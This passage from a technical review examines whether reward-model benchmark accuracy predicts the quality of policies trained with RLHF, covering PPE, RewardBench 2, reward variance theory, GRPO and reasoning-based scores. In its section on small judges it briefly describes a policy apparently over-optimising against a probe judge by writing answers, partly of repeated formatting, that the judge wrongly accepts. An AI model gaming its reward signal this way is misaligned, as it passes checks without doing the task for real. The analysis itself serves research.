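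A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the Arena scores better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues put accuracy on six kinds of prompt, such as coding, maths and hard prompts, on a common scale, then summarised each reward model by its worst category, its best, or something in between. The correlation with the Arena scores reached 0.80 near the worst-category end. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training. This is plausible even for DPO on a fixed set of answers, since picking the top answer out of 16 already favours answers that the reward model overrates.

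### How far nine reward models can go

Frick and colleagues summarise their results with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. The standard way to get a confidence interval is to transform r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41, so the 95% interval for z is 0.22 to 1.82, which converts back to 0.22 to 0.95 for the correlation. The data are compatible with anything from a benchmark that barely predicts the outcome to one that predicts it almost perfectly.

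Even this wide interval is too favourable, because it assumes that the researchers chose one measure in advance. They examined at least 74 correlations, from seven metrics on seven categories of human votes and five metrics on five sets of problems. If 74 independent measures were pure noise, the highest of their correlations with nine outcomes would typically be about 0.75. The real measures overlap heavily, so chance alone would produce a lower maximum, and accuracy was an obvious candidate from the start. But its correlation depends greatly on the choice of category. In the published scores, accuracy correlates with the Arena results at 0.71 over all prompts, 0.79 over coding prompts and 0.57 over maths prompts. The advantage of using the weakest category rather than the average is also too small to establish with nine reward models.

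The correlation of 0.71 depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which come first and second on both accuracy and Arena score. Without them it falls to 0.28, so accuracy would have been little help to a developer choosing among the other seven. Four of the benchmark's authors had also worked on Athene. That could not have influenced the voters, who didn't know which policy was which, but much of the evidence still comes from one closely related pair of reward models.

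PPE's human votes also come from Chatbot Arena, the same website that supplied the votes on the trained policies and most of the training prompts. The benchmark therefore suits a developer who wants to please Chatbot Arena's visitors, but the correlation may be lower for other purposes. DPO also makes the reward model's task easier, because the reward model scores answers from the starting policy once and never scores what the policy writes later. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model and may be more prone to over-optimisation.

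### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested more reward models, using both best-of-N and PPO. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues chose new prompts because earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from the tests that developers later run on the trained policy. If a reward model's training data included those tests, both its benchmark score and the policy's test scores could rise, which would inflate the correlation between them.

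RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results across 113 reward models. Each reward model chose among 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet gone through preference training. The prompts came from seven tests covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Factual accuracy was the most predictive part of the benchmark, while the maths questions predicted maths and coding results especially well.

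Using Tulu 3 8B SFT helped produce this high correlation. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but more of those models' 16 answers were correct, so the choice between answers mattered less and the results were not very informative about the reward models. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies when answers vary a lot in quality, and a developer who samples from a strong policy on easy prompts should expect the benchmark to be less predictive.

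In the PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models they had trained themselves. All runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. They tried various training settings and reported the best saved version of each policy.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones, matched to the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
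| Three poor ones, trained on flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained only on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. "Matched" means that the reward model started from a Tulu model and its training data included the same collection of prompts as the PPO runs.

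All nine decent, matched reward models gave nearly the same result, close to the 60.3 that the Tulu developers reached with DPO on the same preference data. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 in best-of-16, but PPO with it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5.

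### Restriction of range

A benchmark can separate bad reward models from good ones and still fail to put the good ones in order. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose that the outcome rises in a straight line with the benchmark score, plus some random scatter. If b is the slope of the line, s the standard deviation of the scores and v the standard deviation of the scatter, the correlation is

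r = bs / √(b²s² + v²).

Narrowing the range of reward models reduces s but leaves b and v unchanged, so r falls even though the benchmark works as before. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Among the twelve matched reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a standard deviation of 19 points and correlate at 0.88 with the PPO results. Among the nine decent ones, the standard deviation is 6 points, and this narrower spread alone would lower the correlation to about 0.5.

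The actual correlation among the nine is −0.26. With so few reward models, the 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so this is not evidence that higher scores do harm. But the PPO results do level off. A straight line fitted to all twelve reward models predicts that the lowest and highest scorers among the nine will differ by about 5.5 points after PPO, but all nine policies fall within 1.2 points of each other, in no clear order. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs, in which case no benchmark could predict them.

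The levelling-off may not hold for more varied reward models. The nine all started from Tulu models and were trained on overlapping data, whereas Frick and colleagues' nine came from several developers and produced policies that differed enough for voters to notice. However, Malik and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Ivison and colleagues (2024) also found that reward models with different accuracies performed similarly in PPO.

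Other benchmarks besides RewardBench 2 have the same problem. Malik and colleagues published the scores of the same 17 reward models on benchmarks including RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style. The table gives the Pearson correlations of these scores with the PPO results.

| Benchmark | Twelve matched | Nine decent and matched | All except the three poor ones |
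|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.88 | −0.26 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.97 | −0.10 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.97 | −0.32 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | −0.44 | −0.72 |

Every benchmark looks excellent in the first column, which includes the three reward models trained on flipped labels. None is useful in the second column, where the differences between benchmarks are well within chance. The last column is closest to the situation of a developer choosing among public reward models, because few people would publish a reward model trained on flipped labels, but many public reward models don't match the developer's policy. The correlations in that column are negative mainly because the five mismatched reward models scored well on the benchmarks but produced worse policies.

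### Lineage and prompts

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results of those five to differences in lineage and training prompts. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but different developers post-trained them. In a nearly controlled comparison in the appendix, one reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT and two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained on the same preference data for one epoch at the same learning rate. The Llama-based reward models scored higher on RewardBench 2, at about 72 compared with 68, but the policies trained on them with PPO reached only 54.5 and 55.8, compared with 60.4 for the Tulu-based one. The gap also appeared in runs with a smaller KL penalty.

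A mismatch in prompts seemed to lower scores less. Two reward models started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, which doesn't share prompts with the PPO runs. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5. Three reward models in one group and two in the other are too few to estimate precisely how much either mismatch lowers scores.

The cause of the lineage effect is unclear. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and those built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without making the policy's answers more correct. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and one could equally have expected a reward model from the same family to share the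 policy's blind spots and so be worse at correcting them. The reward models may also have differed in the size or spread of their scores, which accuracy doesn't measure.

The effect of shared lineage may also depend on the training method. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, the policy and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model both came from Llama 3.1 8B, yet the policy didn't improve. InternLM2-7B, a reward model from an unrelated family, produced the third-best policy. The reward models differed in too many other ways to rule out a lineage effect in DPO, but shared lineage was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result.

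### Necessary but not sufficient

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training with a reward model. They consider their benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing a ready-made reward model for best-of-N. For PPO, they advise developers to train their own reward model instead of using a high-scoring one directly. The new model should use the high-scoring model's training data and settings but start from a model in the same lineage as the policy.

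The comparison of Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models supports this advice, since the same recipe worked much better on the matching model. But developers who follow it have to train a new reward model for each family of policies. They also can't judge their copy by the original's benchmark score, because the copy may score lower and still train a better policy.

The evidence that accuracy is necessary is weaker than it appears, because it comes mostly from reward models with deliberately flipped labels. The minimum benchmark score needed also appears low. A reward model scoring 49.8 trained as good a policy as one scoring 68.5, and another scoring 41.4 improved the policy by 2.3 points. Only the one scoring 6.1, which nearly always preferred a wrong answer, made the policy clearly worse. A developer can use the benchmark to reject broken reward models, but these results give no reason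 to prefer a reward model scoring 68 to one scoring 60.

### Tests on newer models and other tasks

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They chose 13 reward models with widely varying RewardBench 2 scores and used each to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained with RLOO and averaged three runs for each combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward.

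The Spearman correlation between reward-model accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. In the main experiment, the researchers measured accuracy on the training prompts and took the correct rankings from ArmoRM, the gold reward model, so neither unfamiliar prompts nor a different standard of quality can explain the weak correlation. They report similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, changed the prompts or the gold reward model, or had a GPT model judge the policies. The policies had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, but the results suggest that the weak correlation in policy-gradient training is not limited to Tulu or PPO.

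Specialised benchmarks have sometimes predicted training results much better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a test with 17 reward models and GRPO, starting from the same Tulu model that Malik and colleagues used. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' results, a correlation of at most 0.32. Scores on CARE, a new cultural-knowledge benchmark, explained more than 60%, a correlation of at least 0.77. So accuracy can predict the results of policy-gradient training when the benchmark covers the abilities the developer wants to improve. However, CARE's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

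Benchmarks more often predict best-of-N results well. *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between scores on a tool-calling benchmark and best-of-32 results. The test covered 11 reward models, and the average correlation for individual answer-generating models ranged from 0.62 to 0.94.

For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports that its own benchmark has a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It presents the specialised benchmark as the more reliable predictor, but the reported p-values imply that it tested only nine reward models, far too few to establish such a small difference. The outcome measure was also narrow, since it scored answers by similarity to a counsellor's reference answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, also claims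 to predict best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks.

Restriction of range can also appear on a specialised benchmark. In *R-Align* (2026), the reward models' accuracies on one benchmark all fell between 73% and 76% and had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained policies' performance.

In an experiment in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters had high accuracy on a fixed test set, but a judge with 1.7 billion parameters produced the best policy. The researchers looked at eight groups of four answers per judge from late in training. The larger judge gave almost the same reward to every answer within a group, which left GRPO with little to learn from, while the smaller judge's rewards varied more.

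## Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce, even if it puts every output in the right order. They measure the gaps by the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

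V(x) = E[(r(x,y) − r̄(x))²] = ½ · E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²].

Here y and y′ are independent samples from the policy, E is the average over such samples, and r̄(x) is their average reward. The second form is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled outputs. Outputs that the policy almost never produces barely affect it, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

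### Four outputs and two reward models

Suppose a policy has four possible outputs to a prompt. From best to worst, they are A, B, C and D, and the policy almost never produces D.

| Output | Probability | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | almost 0 | −1 | −1 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly. Model 2 gets B and C the wrong way round, so its accuracy is 5/6.

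Let the policy have one adjustable number θ for each output, with probabilities given by the softmax formula π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ). The gradient of the average reward with respect to θ_y is then

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

With Model 1, the average reward is 0.0065, and the gradient on A is 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.0065) = 0.00135. With Model 2, the average is 0.145, and the gradient on A is 0.1 × (1 − 0.145) = 0.0855, which is 63 times as large. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of A from 10% to 10.02% with Model 1 and to 11.2% with Model 2. The reward variance is 0.00004 with Model 1 and 0.083 with Model 2.

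Multiplying Model 1's scores by a constant would increase the gradient on A, but D limits the increase if the scores have to stay within a fixed range. Model 1's scores run from −1 to 0.02, and the gap between C and D takes up 98% of that span. Stretching the scores to fill the range from −1 to 1 only doubles the gradient on A, to about 0.0026.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores on the policy's own outputs works much better, as long as D never appears among them. Model 1's gradient on A becomes 0.21, compared with 0.30 for Model 2 after the same rescaling. But if one output in a thousand is D, Model 1's standard deviation is five times as large, and its rescaled gradient on A drops to about 0.045.

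Real training also has to estimate the gradient from a few sampled outputs. Razin and colleagues warn that when the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, and scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise too. Doing so did not change the results in their preliminary experiments. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between the scores of good and bad outputs, but they consider the best way to raise reward variance an open question.

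High variance doesn't make a reward model good, either. Suppose a third model swaps A and B instead of B and C, with scores of 0.1, 1, 0 and −1. It has the same accuracy as Model 2 and a higher variance, 0.24. But the gradient on A is −0.036, so training makes A, the best output, rarer and eventually makes B the most common output.

### The three theorems

The theorems concern the time t that training takes to raise the average gold reward on a prompt by some amount γ. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, so time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

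**Low variance forces slow improvement.** If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, then

t ≥ K / V^(1/3),

where K depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. A variance a thousand times lower makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for ordinary language models, and it applies to the proxy reward as well as the gold reward.

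The cube root comes from splitting the outputs into two groups by how far their rewards are from the average. Each output contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability and to this distance. Outputs whose rewards are within c of the average contribute at most a constant times c in total. If V is the variance of the reward, Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the remaining outputs to V/c², so they contribute at most a constant times V/c². Setting c to V^(1/3) makes both limits proportional to V^(1/3), so the gradient is small when the variance is low.

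Razin and colleagues rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly by showing that the variance V can grow no faster than a constant times V^(4/3). This limits how fast V^(−1/3) can fall. When V starts near zero, V^(−1/3) starts very high and takes a long time to come down.

For a policy with a separate θ for every output, as in the example, the bound is stronger:

t ≥ 2n · (1 − e^(−γ/2)) / √V,

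where n is the number of training prompts and V is the variance on the prompt in question. With a single prompt and γ = 0.5, the minimum time is 68 for Model 1 and 1.5 for Model 2.

These are only minimum times, so high variance allows fast improvement but doesn't guarantee it. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, where the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. That improvement is measured in the reward used for training, which may not be the gold reward.

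**A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one.** For any starting policy and any number T, however large, there is a perfectly accurate reward model for which t is at least proportional to T. Another reward model has an accuracy of at most 2/M, where M is the number of possible outputs, or at most 0.2% with 1,000 outputs. For this model, t is at most a constant times 1/π₀(y*), where y* is an output whose gold reward is more than γ above the starting average. This theorem and the next one assume a separate θ for every output, and their upper limits on t require a small KL penalty.

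The proof constructs both models. The accurate one ranks all the outputs correctly but gives them scores between 0 and 1/T, so the variance is at most 1/T². The inaccurate one gives y* a score of 1 and ranks the other outputs in reverse order, with scores near 0. It can correctly rank only the pairs that include y*, which are 2/M of all pairs. Training with it quickly raises the probability of y*, provided the policy already produces y* occasionally.

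Multiplying the scores by T would fix this particular accurate model. But Razin and colleagues note that a reward model can also have low variance because its one extreme score belongs to an output that the policy rarely produces, such as D in the example. In that case, stretching the range of scores helps very little.

The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels, so fast and slow reward models exist at nearly every level. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

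**The best reward model depends on the starting policy.** Suppose there are two good outputs, y₁ and y₂, and two reward models that each give 1 to one of them and −1 to everything else. If a policy often produces y₁ but produces y₂ with a probability of at most 1/T², the model that rewards y₁ trains it in a bounded time. The model that rewards y₂ gives nearly all of the policy's outputs the same score, so training takes a time at least proportional to T. For a policy with the two probabilities reversed, the model that rewards y₂ is faster. Both policies can start with the same average gold reward, so the difference doesn't depend on one starting out better.

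The four-output example behaves similarly. For a weaker policy that produces A 10% of the time, B 45% and D 45%, Model 1's variance rises from 0.00004 to 0.25 and its gradient on A becomes 34 times as large. This dependence on the policy might also contribute to the poor PPO results of reward models whose lineage differs from the policy's.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. The reward model ArmoRM served as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The five differed in the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy; the other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

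Another experiment used an artificial reward model that multiplied the gold rewards by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This keeps the responses to every prompt perfectly ranked but removes nearly all the signal from that half.

To put the scores on a common scale, the researchers sampled ten outputs for each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 outputs. A reward variance of 0.63 therefore means that roughly 63% of the variation in a model's scores is between outputs to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which doesn't help the policy choose among outputs. Multiplying all the scores by one constant doesn't change these shares.

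| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's outputs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback outputs | Rank by gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Artificial | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The last column ranks the six models by how much gold reward rose after one epoch, when the policy had seen half of the training prompts. The perfectly accurate model came fifth. This ranking follows from the published rank correlations, since no other order fits them.

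Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28. The best predictor, at 0.94, was the average of reward variance and an accuracy figure that covered both kinds of output. The 95% intervals are wide because there were only six reward models: 0.07 to 0.98 for variance, −0.89 to 0.69 for on-policy accuracy, and 0.54 to 0.99 for the combination.

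The artificial model strongly affects these figures. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy give the same order, so each has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gold gain. On-policy accuracy looks useless only because the artificial model combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. Including that model is a fair way to test whether low variance can hold back a perfect ranking, and the result shows that it can. But the experiment can't show that variance is a better guide than on-policy accuracy for choosing among reward models that a developer might actually train. Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs is a poor guide with or without the artificial model, and its rank correlation among the five trained models is −0.3.

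Variance correlated even more strongly, at 0.98, with the rise in the reward used for training. This is partly because each model's rise is measured in units of its own overall standard deviation. A model with a larger share of its variation within prompts will therefore show a larger rise for the same improvement in ranking.

More surprisingly, in the first couple of epochs, training on some proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This fits the theory, because the gold reward's variance was 0.256, lower than that of any of the five trained models.

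The researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, changing one aspect at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the gain in gold reward.

| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
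| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance alone was a much weaker predictor for the smaller model. In the third setting, the five trained models had similar variances, from 0.685 to 0.755, which Razin and colleagues say probably explains the low correlation. In the last setting, they scaled the rewards so that every model had the same average variance during training, and accuracy was then a slightly better predictor than the original variance. Accuracy and variance combined were the best predictor in all five settings, which supports using both measures more than it supports replacing accuracy with variance.

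### Public reward models on six policies

In a second experiment, the researchers trained six policies with each of four public reward models, none of them artificial. The reward models' RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9.

The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for all six policies. It also raised training reward the most every time, but it never raised gold reward the most. Its accuracy on the policies' own outputs was 64% to 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three.

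A different reward model came first for each of the three policies with about 1 billion parameters, which is consistent with the third theorem. RM-Tulu-V2-8B came first for Llama-3.2-1B after supervised fine-tuning, despite scoring only 74.5 on RewardBench. But GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the highest benchmark score, came first for all three policies with about 3 billion parameters, though one of its leads was much smaller than the variation between runs. A developer who chose the benchmark leader would have been right for four of the six policies.

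### Best-of-N and longer training

The variance problem does not arise in best-of-N. However small its score gaps, a perfectly accurate reward model picks the same output as the gold reward from any set of samples, so no other reward model can do better. Best-of-N therefore reverses the ranking of the two models in the four-output example. In best-of-4, Model 1 always returns the best output in the sample. Model 2 returns A whenever A is among the samples, but 57% of the time the four samples include both B and C without A, and it then returns C rather than B.

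Accuracy also matters more as training continues. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiment for six epochs, or three passes over the prompts. With proxy rewards, the gold reward levelled off sooner than in training on the gold reward directly, and over-optimisation could make it fall. Accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. The theorems therefore matter most when training is short, as it commonly is with learned reward models. A developer who can run more steps can more easily tolerate a reward model that teaches slowly than one that rewards the wrong outputs.

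### GRPO and the spread within a group

GRPO removes much of the difference in score size. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group average) / (group standard deviation).

An output's advantage determines how strongly an update raises or lowers its probability. In a group containing A, B, C and C, the advantage of A is 1.51 with Model 1 and 1.72 with Model 2, so Model 1's tiny gaps hardly matter. They do matter if D replaces one C, because Model 1 then gives A an advantage of 0.60 and C an advantage of 0.55, and the update barely favours A over C.

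Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help when all the scores in a group are equal, because the formula then divides zero by zero. According to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), standard versions of GRPO set the advantages to zero in this case, so the reward contributes nothing to the update.

The spread of rewards within a group still matters when rewards take only two values, such as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the gradient is then at most a constant times the group's standard deviation, even after the advantages are divided by it. The average size of the advantages is 1 when half the answers are correct and 0.66 when one in eight is correct. With such rewards, a low spread means the question is too easy or too hard for the policy, not necessarily that the reward is at fault.

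Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO with the four public reward models and three of the smaller policies.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.131 (0.405) | 0.290 (0.500) | 0.150 (0.261) |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.067 (0.528) | 0.281 (0.562) | 0.159 (0.323) |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.101 (0.544) | 0.274 (0.600) | 0.139 (0.299) |
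| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.080 (0.549) | 0.279 (0.644) | 0.140 (0.336) |

The first number is the gain in gold reward, and the number in brackets is the reward variance. For Pythia-1B, the lowest-variance reward model was clearly the best. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. There is no sign in these results that higher variance helps under GRPO, but a comparison of only four reward models per policy could easily miss a modest effect.

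Accuracy doesn't explain the results either. The researchers sampled only two outputs per prompt, so after the division the higher-scored output always gets the same positive advantage and the lower-scored one the same negative advantage. Since only the order of the two scores affects training, on-policy accuracy should matter a lot. Yet the two GRM models both ranked 70.0% of Pythia-1B's output pairs correctly, and one produced twice the gain of the other. Which pairs a reward model ranks incorrectly may matter more here than how many.

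### A larger judge with nearly constant scores

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which a small judge trained a better policy than a larger, more accurate one. Spread might matter here even under GRPO. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts with rubrics, and only the judge that supplied the reward changed between runs. Most of the judges were probes, each consisting of an unchanged Qwen3 model and a small classifier that read its internal activations. The classifier, trained on GPT-4o's labels, estimated the probability that an answer met a given criterion. One other judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote out its verdicts instead.

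The fixed test measured agreement with GPT-4o by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that answers met and criteria they missed. GPT-4o also graded the final policies on 100 other prompts. The starting policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on the fixed test | Average reward late in training | Standard deviation within groups | Final policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
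| 8B probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

Even the judge with written verdicts trained a better policy than the 8B probe did, although the judge was far less accurate. The 0.6B and 4B probes had macro-F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.851, and their policies scored 0.562 and 0.588. Of the four probes, the second least accurate produced the best policy.

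The researchers suggest that the 8B probe's lack of variation within groups explains the result. But GRPO would rescale standard deviations of 0.0005 and 0.032 to the same size, so small gaps between scores can't alone be the cause. They would do harm if they mostly reflected noise instead of quality, because GRPO would amplify the noise.

Over-optimisation is at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers measured the spread at step 800, after the policy had trained against the judge for a long time. By then the 8B probe was giving almost full marks to every answer, while GPT-4o gave the policy about half marks on the test prompts. One answer, which consisted partly of repeated formatting fragments, got zero from GPT-4o. The policy may have learned to write answers that the probe wrongly accepts, which would make the constant scores a result of the failure rather than its cause. Measuring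 the spread at the start of training, as Razin and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence is also limited. The spread figures rest on only 32 answers per judge, and each policy score comes from a single training run. The 95% intervals for the two probes' policies, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, barely overlap, but they account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between runs. The 1.7B probe's reported accuracy is also for a different version from the one used to train the policy. The researchers fitted the tested version on 2,400 labelled answers and the training version on 500.

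## Cheaper tests meant to predict the trained model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, estimate that training one policy with a reward model takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so teams try most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all. Researchers proposed several tests in 2026 that need less compute. Some score the reward model on fixed examples but measure something other than general accuracy, while others start from the outputs of actual policies.

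### Right verdicts for the right reasons

Some reward models are language models that compare two answers in writing before giving a verdict. *R-Align* proposes checking their reasons as well as their verdicts. In its example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder answer, but only because that answer has a bulleted list. Training uses only the verdict, so the bad reason does no harm on this pair. But a policy trained with this reward model might learn to write lists instead of kind answers.

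Label accuracy is another name for pairwise accuracy. The F-score is the share of pairs on which the verdict is correct and the reasons are sound. For example, Qwen3-14B had a label accuracy of 74.1% on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human reviews. Its reasons were unsound for 40% of its correct verdicts, so its F-score was 74.1% × 0.6 = 44.5%.

A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, judges the reward model's reasons. It first writes a reference explanation for each pair, either by merging comments from three human reviewers or, where the dataset has only a label, by working out why the labelled answer is better. It then picks out the reference's decisive points and checks whether the reward model's explanation includes them. An explanation fails if it offers only vague praise, or if it complains about tone when the real problem was a calculation error. On 53 explanations, all written by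 Qwen3-14B, these judgments matched human ones with an F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.90.

The researchers tested whether the F-score predicts training results by using PPO to train Qwen3-8B with different reward models and averaging each policy's results on eight public tests. The starting policy averaged 53.9.

| Reward model | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | F-score, HelpSteer3 | Policy average |
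|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 (inferred) |

The F-score had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with the policy average on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. On the other two datasets, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.963 for the F-score and 0.382 and 0.220 for label accuracy.

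*R-Align* doesn't state how many reward models these figures cover, but the published scores suggest they cover the seven in the table. Setting the missing policy average for RRM-32B to 54.8 reproduces five of the six correlations. The sixth, for the F-score on RewardBench 2, comes out at 0.89 instead of 0.92. With seven reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.68 to 0.99 for the F-score on HelpSteer3 and −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy, so they overlap.

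Much of the gap between the two measures comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations across the three datasets are 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the F-score. The F-score is still ahead on all three, but label accuracy no longer looks useless. The researchers also built the F-score around what they found in RRM-32B's explanations, which they examined because its policy collapsed even though its accuracy was close to Qwen3-14B's. Since the F-score was designed to explain that one failure, it should be tested on other reward models.

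The best evidence for the F-score is a comparison within the table. The researchers trained two reward models of each size on the same data with the same settings, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other only for correct verdicts with sound reasons. The two had nearly identical label accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena at both sizes, but the policies trained with the second kind were 2.1 and 2.3 points better. Smaller differences in F-score were less informative. Training the 14B model on verdicts alone lowered its F-score from 44.5 to 40.1, but the policy trained with it did slightly better than the policy trained with the original model.

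Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion using reasons written by people. They split each human explanation into separate points and measured the share of these points that appeared in a model's top five reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. The scores hardly depended on which language model matched the reasons to the human points. Training a reward model to give human-like reasons as well as correct verdicts also led to better policies, with a 7% gain in creative writing.

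### High NDCG, low Spearman

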